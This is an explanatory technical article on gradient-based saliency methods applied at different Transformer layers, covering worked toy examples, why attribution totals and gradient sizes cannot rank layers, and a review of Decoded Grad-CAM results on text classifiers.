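# Gradient-Based Saliency Across Transformer Layers: Finding the Informative Layers and the Limits of Merging Them

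## What are gradient-based saliency and a Transformer layer?

Gradient-based saliency is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each method gives every part of the input a number for how much that part affects the output. The parts might be the words of a film review that a classifier labels negative, or the patches of a photograph that a vision model labels "dog". The numbers, called saliency, attribution or relevance scores, come from gradients, the same kind of derivatives that training uses to adjust a network's weights. In current usage, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), attribution means dividing the credit for one prediction among the input features, usually with a signed number for each.

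The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models and many vision models. It is a stack of layers that all have the same form. A researcher can compute saliency scores at the input or output of any layer, and the scores depend on which point the researcher chooses.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A classifier might have to label the two-word review "dull film" as positive or negative. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are two. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Transformer for translation, using embeddings with 512 entries. That model also added a vector for each token's position to its embedding, because nothing else in the design recorded word order.

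The embeddings then pass through the layers, also known as blocks. A layer has two parts, and the first of them, self-attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. A softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at each position is the weighted sum of the values:

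$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. Suppose the position of "film" puts half its weight on "dull" and half on itself. Its attention output is then the average of their value vectors, so the vector at "film" also carries information about "dull". The original Transformer ran eight of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer and combined their results.

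The second part is a feed-forward network, which applies two linear transformations with a ReLU between them. A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network processes each position separately, so no information moves between words in this step.

A residual connection around each part adds the part's input to its output, so the original embedding remains as one term in a growing sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this sum the residual stream, to which every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output. Each layer also normalises its vectors by shifting and rescaling the entries to a standard mean and spread, then applying a learned scaling. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, whereas modern models normalise before each part.

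A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs at one position. The last layer produces one for every position, but the models discussed here compute their output from only the one at the readout position. Many classifiers place a special token named CLS at the start of the text and feed its final hidden state to a small classification network. A text generator multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry to get a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Information from the other words can reach the readout position only through attention in one or more of the layers.

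Classifiers and generators also differ in which positions can exchange information. In an encoder, such as BERT or its variant RoBERTa, every position can draw on every other. Generators use a decoder, in which a mask removes all later positions from the attention sum. The first token's hidden state therefore never contains information about the rest of the sentence in a decoder, but it can contain information about all of it after a single encoder layer. The 2017 Transformer had a six-layer encoder for the source sentence and a six-layer decoder for the translation. Vision Transformers are usually encoders that process image patches instead of words.

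### The gradient and gradient × activation

A gradient method needs a single number to differentiate. In a classifier this is normally the logit of one class, and in a generator it is the logit or log-probability of one next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that standard gradient methods all share this restriction. A saliency map therefore explains one chosen output on one input, so the maps for "negative" and "positive" can look quite different on the same review.

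Let $y$ be the chosen output and $x_i$ the vector at position $i$. Each entry of the plain gradient $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $y$ would change if the corresponding entry of $x_i$ changed slightly. Researchers commonly use the length of this gradient vector as the token's score. The score measures sensitivity, has no sign, and doesn't directly depend on the size of $x_i$.

Gradient × activation brings the vector back in. It multiplies gradient and vector entry by entry and adds up the products:

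$$s_i=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,k}}\;x_{i,k}$$

At the input, this score is usually called gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard reading of it as a first-order estimate of how much the output $y$ would fall if the input vector were set to zero. A negative score means that $y$ should rise.

The "dull film" example is small enough to do by hand if the vectors have only two entries. Let the embedding of "dull" be (2, −1) and that of "film" (1, −2). The model has one layer, with attention and a residual connection but no feed-forward network or normalisation, and the values are simply the embeddings. The position of "film" puts weight ½ on each word, and these weights stay fixed. The readout position is the last one, so the hidden state that counts is

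$$h_{\text{film}}=(1,-2)+\tfrac12(2,-1)+\tfrac12(1,-2)=(2.5,\,-3.5)$$

and the score for "negative" is $y=0.5\times2.5+0.2\times(-3.5)=0.55$. The word "dull" reaches the readout only through attention, with a factor of ½. The word "film" arrives through both attention and the residual connection, with a factor of 1½. Multiplying the readout weights (0.5, 0.2) by these factors gives the gradients at the embeddings.

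| | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Gradient of $y$ | (0.25, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.3) |
| Length of the gradient | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 |

The plain gradient gives "film" three times the score of "dull", and gradient × activation reverses the order. Both are right, since a small change to "film" would change the output more, but "dull" contributes more to the current output of 0.55. The two products add up to exactly 0.55 only because this toy model is linear. In a real Transformer, the attention weights depend on the embeddings and the feed-forward networks add further nonlinearity, so the scores are approximations and their sum can be far from the output.

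### Integrated Gradients

A gradient gives a function's slope at a single point, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though increasing $x$ from 0 caused the entire rise in output. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. At $x=1$, the output is 0.993 higher than at $x=0$, but the slope is 0.034.

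Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$. For text the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each embedding, and for images a black picture. With $F$ for the network's output, the score of the $i$-th entry is

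$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and a token's score is the sum over its entries. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, each of which costs a forward and a backward pass. Gradient × input is the crudest version of the same calculation, with a zero baseline and a single point at the input itself.

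IG scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. As $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate gives the total change in output. The $i$-th term integrates to the IG score of $x_i$, so the scores add up to that total. In the example with slope 0.034, IG returns the full 0.993.

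Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each variable ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes along the path. Both results are correct for their baselines, so an IG map is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

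### Grad-CAM and the step to hidden layers

Grad-CAM comes from image recognition and worked on hidden layers from the start. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, in which each unit responds to a limited patch of the image and a layer's output keeps the image's spatial layout. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each holding the values of one feature across all locations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ locations to get one weight per feature, forms the weighted sum of the maps, and keeps the positive part:

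$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. Keeping them raised the error rate in locating objects on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. When they applied the method to different layers, the best-looking maps tended to come from the deepest convolutional layer, and shallower layers located the object progressively worse. They judged this by looking at example maps for a "tiger cat" from convolutional networks, so the comparison cannot show which layer of a Transformer to use.

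*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) adapts Grad-CAM to text classifiers. At each position, its formula multiplies the gradient by the hidden state, sums over the features and sets negative totals to zero. This is gradient × activation followed by a ReLU, without the original Grad-CAM's averaging over positions. "Grad-CAM" can therefore refer to two different calculations, depending on the paper.

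The other methods apply to a hidden layer just as easily. They treat the hidden states at layer $l$ as the input to the layers above, with the embeddings counted as layer 0 by convention. The plain gradient and gradient × activation then use the hidden state $h_i$ in place of $x_i$. For IG, the path runs from a baseline hidden state to the actual one, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the two. Scores at layer $l$ reflect only the computation above that layer, so they don't show how the lower layers built the hidden states.

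Researchers commonly apply gradient-based saliency at a Transformer layer. For example, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a study of language models in clinical neuroscience, applies gradient × activation and the layer version of IG at the 22nd and final layer of the encoder ModernBERT.

### Testing a map by taking inputs away

There is no ground truth for a word's importance, so researchers test a saliency map by removing or revealing inputs in order of their scores and observing how the model's output changes. These faithfulness tests have two standard forms.

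*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined deletion and insertion for images. Deletion starts from the full picture and removes pixels, most important first. If the map is good, the probability of the predicted class drops sharply early on, so the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed is small. Insertion starts from an almost empty picture and adds pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better.

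For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to a constant value. They found that blurring a small region does little, because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the revealed region can itself act as evidence. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

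The versions for text are called hiding and revealing. Hou and Castanon replace tokens with a mask token, exclude them from attention, and record the classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset as the hidden share grows. Their main text describes hiding the least important tokens first, but their appendix gives the opposite order, and only that order fits their scoring, in which a lower area under the hiding curve is better. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a random order of tokens scored 0.77 for hiding and 0.748 for revealing. Grad-CAM at the embeddings did somewhat better on both, scoring 0.713 and 0.797.

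A good area under the deletion or insertion curve is weaker evidence than it seems. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that a score may drop after deletion only because the network never saw such a damaged input in training. The two tests can also rank layers differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out a few regions sharply do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps, which include useful secondary detail, do better on insertion.

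### One decision, many maps

In the toy model, the most important word changes with the layer, even though the model, decision and method stay the same. At the embeddings, gradient × activation gave "dull" 0.4 and "film" 0.15. One layer up, the output depends only on the hidden state at the readout position, "film", so the position of "dull" has a gradient of zero and a score of zero. The position of "film" gets 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.55, the entire output. Its hidden state now contains information from "dull", an effect known as context mixing, so its score includes the contribution of "dull".

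A 12-layer classifier produces 13 such maps for each decision, one for the embeddings and one for each layer. Hou and Castanon observed in 2023 that explanation methods for Transformer language models concentrated on the embedding layer, while the 2026 study of ModernBERT used the last layer. Anyone who wants a single explanation has to choose one layer or merge the scores of all layers into one map.

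## What can it mean for one layer to carry the most signal?

Choosing one of the 13 maps takes a criterion. At least five are in use, and they can pick out different layers for the same decision:

- Gradient size. The best layer is the one whose hidden states have the largest gradients, so the output reacts most strongly to small changes there.
- Total attribution. The best layer is the one whose scores add up to the most over all positions.
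- Faithful ranking. The best layer orders the words so well that removing them in that order changes the output fastest. Hou and Castanon picked layers of text classifiers with tests of this kind.
- Map quality. The best layer gives the sharpest map, or the one most specific to a class. Researchers who work on images often think in these terms. *SkipPLUS* (2024), for example, leaves out the first few layers to explain vision models better, and *LeGrad* (2024) points out that weighting attention by its gradients makes a map class-specific.
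- Effect of removal. The best layer is the one that the model can least do without.

Gradient size and total attribution turn out to be poor ways to rank layers, mostly for mathematical reasons that apply to any Transformer.

### A layer's hidden states and its update

Removing a layer deletes only what that layer adds. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) does this by passing a layer's input directly to the next layer. Saliency scores at a layer, however, are computed for its hidden states, which also contain what the embeddings and earlier layers added.

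The "dull film" model shows the difference between scoring updates and scoring hidden states. Its one layer adds (1.5, −1.5) to the vector at "film". With the readout weights (0.5, 0.2), this update contributes 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 to the output, and the embedding of "film" contributes the remaining 0.1. The scores of the hidden states, however, add up to 0.55 both at the embeddings and after the layer.

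The same split is possible in large models. Ferrando and colleagues write a generator's logits as a sum with one term for the embedding at the last position and one for every attention head and feed-forward network that adds to it. One can rank layers by these terms, but the ranking covers only direct contributions, so a layer whose output mainly serves as input to later layers ranks low. The split also treats the final normalisation as fixed, although the normalising factor depends on all the terms together.

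### Why totals cannot rank layers

Layer conductance extends Integrated Gradients (IG) from the input to hidden layers. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$, meaning one entry of a hidden state, as

$$\text{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

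The input still moves along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$. At each point, the product of the two derivatives is the part of the gradient with respect to $x_i$ that passes through $y$. Adding up the conductances at one position gives a score for that position.

Now add up all the units of a layer. By the chain rule, the products $\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$ sum to $\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$, so what remains is the ordinary IG formula, summed over the inputs:

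$$\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{layer}}\text{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The right-hand side is the same for every layer. If the score for "negative" is 2.1 on the review and 0.3 on the baseline, the conductances add up to 1.8 at the embeddings, at layer 6 and at layer 12. This holds as long as the units form a full layer, meaning that every path from input to output passes through them. The hidden states at all positions, taken after the residual addition, qualify. The output of an attention block alone doesn't, because the residual connection carries information around it.

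Conductance can still separate important units from unimportant ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance from an image classifier with 5,484 filters (groups of units that detect the same feature). On average, removing 3.7 filters changed the predicted label, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. Gradient × activation correlated better than conductance with the effect of removing single filters (0.92 against 0.79). Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient.

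Many researchers instead apply IG directly to the chosen layer, starting from a baseline hidden state $h'$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is also IG on the hidden layer, but along the curved path that the hidden states follow as the input moves in a straight line. If $h'$ is the hidden state that the model produces on the baseline input, both paths have the same endpoints and therefore give the same total attribution, though its division among positions can differ.

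The totals can differ between layers when researchers choose a new baseline at each layer, such as hidden states of all zeros. Suppose again that the score on the review is 2.1, and that it becomes 0.5 when layer 3's hidden states are set to zero and −1.0 when layer 9's are. The IG totals are then 1.6 and 3.1. Layer 9 has the larger total only because of how the layers above it respond to all-zero hidden states, which probably never occurred in training.

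Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, has a constant total by design. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, start from its basic rule. With activations $a_j$ at one layer and weights $W_{ji}$ to the next, the relevance of unit $j$ is

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{a_jW_{ji}}{\sum_k a_kW_{ki}}\,R_i$$

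Each unit $i$ in the upper layer distributes its relevance among the lower units in proportion to what each contributed to it. These shares add up to one, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

When two layers' scores have the same sum, adding up absolute values instead gives a higher total to the layer where positive and negative scores cancel more, whether or not that layer is more informative about the decision. For example, scores of 5 and −4 at one layer and 1 and 0 at another both add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 9 and 1.

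Gradient × activation has no fixed total, so its totals vary between layers, but these differences don't reliably show how much each layer contributes. The score is zero where the output has levelled off, however much the unit contributed. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the score can also exceed the unit's contribution. For example, if $z=\max(y-1,0)$ and $y=1.01$, the output is 0.01 but the score is 1.01.

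### What normalisation does to gradients

Normalisation causes a more systematic error. In a model that normalises before each part of a layer, one last normalisation usually stands between the final hidden state and the output. The output then depends on the direction of that hidden state and hardly at all on its length. A two-entry version is

$$f(h)=\frac{w\cdot h}{|h|},\qquad \nabla f(h)=\frac{1}{|h|}\left(w-\frac{w\cdot h}{|h|^2}\,h\right)$$

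With $h=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the length of $h$ is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is $\tfrac15\big[(1,0)-0.12\,(3,4)\big]=(0.128,\,-0.096)$.

| | $h=(3,4)$ | $h=(6,8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | (0.128, −0.096) | (0.064, −0.048) |
| Length of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.384 − 0.384 = 0 | 0.384 − 0.384 = 0 |
| Gradient × activation, with $\lvert h\rvert$ held constant | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

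Doubling the hidden state halves the gradient but doesn't change the output. A layer whose hidden states have larger norms can therefore look less important even though the decision is the same.

The zero in the fourth row follows from $f(th)=f(h)$, which holds for every positive $t$. The derivative of $f(th)$ with respect to $t$ is therefore zero, and at $t=1$ it equals $h\cdot\nabla f(h)$. Gradient × activation estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero, but shrinking it has no effect until it is almost zero. At the output of the last layer, the readout position's score is thus zero for any input and any class.

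One step earlier, the total can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that $(3,4)$ is the sum of an earlier state $(2,4)$ and a feed-forward update $(1,0)$. The feed-forward network reads a normalised copy of the earlier state, so scaling that state does not change the update. The score of the earlier state is then $0.128\times2-0.096\times4=-0.128$, exactly minus the score of the update, although the output is 0.6. The score measures only how a longer earlier state would dilute the update.

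IG with a zero baseline is also unreliable at the same place. Moving from zero to $h$ changes only the vector's length, so the output jumps at the start of the path and then stays flat. The exact integral gives the correct total, but a sum over 20 evenly spaced points can miss almost all of it.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how far this problem reaches. They treat gradient × input as a form of LRP and check one component at a time whether it conserves relevance. For LayerNorm, the standard normalisation, with input $x$ and output $y$, they prove that

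$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance remains. Relevance can still bypass the normalisation through a residual connection, except at the final normalisation or in older designs that normalise after each addition.

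Attention breaks conservation in a different way. Its output is a weighted average of vectors, and the weights depend on those same vectors. The totals would match if the weights were constant. Ali and colleagues find that the varying weights add a term, which depends on the covariance between the match scores and the vectors that the head averages. This covariance is rarely zero, since the scores come from the same vectors. The explanation therefore overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others.

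To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants when computing gradients, then use gradient × input as usual. The last row of the table above shows that doing this for $|h|$ recovers the full output of 0.6. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the sums of ordinary gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output. With the fix, the sums followed the output closely on digits and film reviews, apart from small gaps that probably come from constant terms in the linear layers.

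The word rankings improved too. Ali and colleagues tested them on SST-2, scoring each by the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A random order scored 0.664 and gradient × input 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, holding only the normalising factor constant gave 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. Normalisation was evidently the larger problem here. In the reverse test, which removes the least relevant words first, each change helped and the combination did best. All these scores were for the input, so the experiment supports the remedy but doesn't compare maps from different layers.

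### How hidden states grow with depth

The halving effect matters more because hidden states usually differ in length across layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. To change the sum noticeably, a later layer must add a longer vector, which makes the sum grow even faster. Designs that normalise after each addition avoid this growth.

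Hidden-state norms generally grow with depth, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, or nearly a factor of five from layer 5 to layer 41. The first token behaved differently, and in some other models the hidden states shrank over part of the depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by factors of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyses. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Such figures depend a good deal on which layers are compared and how the first token is treated.

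*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) shows how a vector's length affects the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides the vector by its root mean square (rms) and multiplies the entries by learned weights $\gamma$. The gradient grows by at most a factor of $\max|\gamma|/\text{rms}(x)$. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed large entries of a hidden state one after another, and the product of gradient length and rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. That fits an inverse relation, but the test covered a narrow range, because removing the largest entry changed the rms by only about 5 per cent.

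Dividing out the length of the hidden states wouldn't make gradients comparable, for two reasons. First, the learned weights $\gamma$ also tend to grow with depth, as Srivastava and Kanan found in 16 language models, and this counteracts the shrinking of the gradient. Second, the residual connection passes the gradient back without rescaling it. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient's length usually changed little across one attention block, but a change of 5 per cent per layer would compound to a factor of ten over 48 layers.

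Positions within one layer can differ even more. Text generators often put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In six models, Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the first token that were typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens. They differentiated the training loss over many predictions, so the ratio for a single chosen output may be different. They also took the gradients after the normalisation. Passing back through the normalisation shrinks the first token's gradient, because that token's hidden state is long, so anyone reporting a layer's gradients needs to say whether they come from before or after it.

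### Why the map narrows towards the readout position

Suppose that all these problems of scale had a solution. The shape of the map would still change with depth in a way that has little to do with the particular decision. In the toy model, "dull" had a gradient of zero after the last layer. The same holds in any model that computes its output only from the final hidden state at the readout position, $h_r^L$:

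$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^L}=0\qquad\text{for every position } i\neq r$$

In an encoder that predicts from the CLS token alone, every gradient method gives all other positions a score of exactly zero at the last layer's output, so the saliency map for that output contains no words.

The IG scores at each layer sum to the same total, $F(x)-F(x')$. If the baseline replaces the words but keeps the CLS token, the CLS embedding doesn't change along the path, so its IG score is zero and the entire total is assigned to the words. At the output of the last layer, the entire total is assigned to the CLS position, because the prediction is read from there. The attribution must therefore move from the words to the CLS position somewhere between the embeddings and the last layer's output.

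Convolutional image classifiers that average over all locations before the final classification don't have this limit, because every location receives a gradient. Cheng et al. (2025) cite this difference in explaining why Grad-CAM fails to highlight the right regions in a vision Transformer, where only the class token feeds the classifier. The old advice to use the deepest layer therefore doesn't apply directly to these models. Grad-CAM users commonly choose the input of the last attention block instead, where the image patches still have one route to the output.

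Csordás and colleagues computed IG maps at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B for an arithmetic prompt and for a question that needs two facts. For the arithmetic prompt, all tokens stayed about equally important until the middle of the model and mattered little after that. The result for the two-fact question was less clear, but the second half of the model again showed little effect. Replacing single hidden states with an average one gave similar results. These are only two prompts, so the midpoint is a rough guide to where the map narrows.

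Late layers can still affect the prediction even where a map of the prompt's words would be nearly blank. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half.

### Which comparisons remain

Shares are safer to compare across layers than totals. With the same output, baseline and path, one can compare the fraction of the conductance at the readout position in layer 4 with the fraction in layer 8. Large scores of opposite sign complicate this, since a single position can then hold more than 100 per cent of the total. Allouche and Keshet use shares within the input layer to measure how much a model relies on an image or sound and how much on text. They found that hallucinations, answers that conflict with the image or sound, often arise when the model relies less on that input.

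Rankings from different layers are comparable if every layer gets the same faithfulness test, with the same inputs, replacement token and output measure. Multiplying all of a layer's scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so the overall length of the hidden states doesn't affect the ranking, though differences in length between positions still can. The output of the last layer has to be excluded, because all words tie at zero except perhaps the one at the readout position. Using this test also means assuming that a score at position 5 of layer 9 is a score for the fifth word, which context mixing makes doubtful.

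Sharpness needs a correction for depth, because the final layer's map in these models has a single bright position, the readout, which makes it as sharp as a map can be. A fairer test measures how the scores are spread across the other positions, or compares the maps of two classes at the same layer.

Finding the layer that contributes most requires comparing the layers' updates. Csordás and colleagues divide the length of each layer's update by the length of the hidden state it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, this ratio dropped sharply near the middle layers and rose again in the last few. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar decline in the later layers of Qwen, Phi and Llama models. The ratio avoids the scale problem, but a short update can still change the prediction when the top candidates have similar scores. Skipping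 the layer and measuring the change in output is therefore a more direct test.

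## How were the most informative layers of a text classifier found?

A faithfulness test requires scores for words, but a hidden layer only has scores for positions, and each position's link to its original word weakens as the model mixes in context. In 2023, Hou and Castanon tried to address this by decoding hidden states back into words. They scored the layers of a 12-layer text classifier this way, then hid and revealed words in order of their scores. On film reviews, the order from layer 7 did best and clearly beat the order from the embeddings. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the comparison changes both the layer and the decoding.

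### From positions to words

The decoder is the language-model head from RoBERTa's pretraining, during which the model learns to predict words hidden from a text. This head is a small network on top of the last layer that turns each final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a classifier, researchers usually replace the head with a classification network and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Hou and Castanon keep the original head and apply it to the fine-tuned classifier's hidden states at whichever layer they want to explain.

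They call the method Decoded Grad-CAM. At layer $l$ it has six steps:

1. Run the classifier and store the hidden states $h_l$, a table with one row per position.
2. Compute the gradient × activation score $a_j$ of each position $j$ for the predicted class's logit.
3. Apply the language-model head to each row of $h_l$. The output $P_l$ has one row per position and one column per vocabulary token, and each row adds up to one.
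4. Keep only the columns of tokens that occur in the text, and swap rows and columns. In the resulting matrix $D_l$, the entry $D_{ij}$ is the probability that the head gives to input token $i$ at position $j$.
5. At each position, keep the $\tau$ largest of these probabilities and set the others to zero.
6. Add up the position scores for each token, weighted by its probabilities, and replace a negative total with zero:

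$$s_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j D_{ij}\,a_j\Big)$$

Any method that scores hidden states can replace gradient × activation in the second step.

The review "dull film" illustrates the decoding. Suppose the classifier has several layers, so both positions still have a gradient at layer $l$. For the class "negative", position 1 (where "dull" entered) scores 0.8 and position 2 (where "film" entered) scores −0.3. The head gives "dull" a probability of 0.7 at position 1. It also gives "dull" a probability of 0.4 at position 2, because the hidden state at position 2 has taken in information from "dull".

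| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.8 | −0.3 | |
| Probability of "dull" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44 |
| Probability of "film" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07, so 0 |

With $\tau=1$, each position passes its score only to its most probable input token. Position 1 gives 0.56 to "dull", and position 2 gives −0.15 to "film", which the ReLU sets to zero.

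The paper's pseudocode, unlike its formula, applies the ReLU at each position before adding, so the −0.3 at position 2 counts as zero. Without the cut, "dull" then gets 0.56 and "film" gets 0.08. Evidence against the class can cancel evidence for it only in the formula. The paper also gives no value of $\tau$ for its experiments, so anyone who repeats them has to choose both $\tau$ and when to apply the ReLU.

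Some of the score is not assigned to any token. In the example, the head gives 20 per cent of its probability at position 1 to words outside the review, so that share of the 0.8 is lost. The sum of the token scores therefore has no fixed relation to the output, and only their order is useful. Repeated words also share one score, since $D_l$ has a single row for each distinct token. For example, one SST-2 sentence describes a film as "more romantic, more emotional and ultimately more satisfying", and all three uses of "more" get the same score.

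The method is cheap. It needs one backward pass, no labels and no further training.

### What the tests found

Hou and Castanon used the 12-layer RoBERTa-base model on two datasets, SST-2 and AG News. For SST-2, they tested on the 872 validation sentences. AG News has 7,600 test items from news articles, which the classifier sorts into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

The competing explanations came from two software packages. AllenNLP Interpret provided three gradient methods for SST-2: the plain gradient, which the package calls Simple; an average of gradients over noisy copies of the embeddings; and Integrated Gradients (IG) with ten points on the path. Thermostat provided seven methods for AG News. One estimates Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when tokens are added to the input in random order, estimated here from 25 orders. Another, occlusion,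 replaces three tokens at a time with a neutral baseline and records how the prediction changes.

The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves, where higher is better for revealing and lower is better for hiding. The paper lists areas only for the layers that did best on each dataset.

| Word order from | SST-2 revealing | SST-2 hiding | AG News revealing | AG News hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
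| Random | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grad-CAM at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 9 | – | – | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
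| Occlusion | – | – | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |

On SST-2, layer 7 improves on the embeddings by 0.070 for revealing and 0.104 for hiding, and the other three layers in the table also beat the embeddings on both tests. Grad-CAM at the embeddings is a fairer baseline than IG, because the AllenNLP methods ran on RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more accurate model. Higher accuracy raises the whole curve, which helps those methods in the revealing test, where layer 7 still beat them, but hurts them in the hiding test, where a lower curve is better. The gap between 0.756 and 0.609 for hiding could therefore come partly from the difference in models.

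The AG News comparison doesn't have this problem, since Thermostat also uses RoBERTa-base, but the result is more modest. Layer 6 comes third in the revealing test, and the top four methods score within 0.011 of each other. Even a random order scores 0.829, probably because a few words are often enough to recognise a news topic, so this test does little to separate good methods. The hiding test separates them better, with Shapley values improving on a random order by 0.274 and layer 6 by 0.102.

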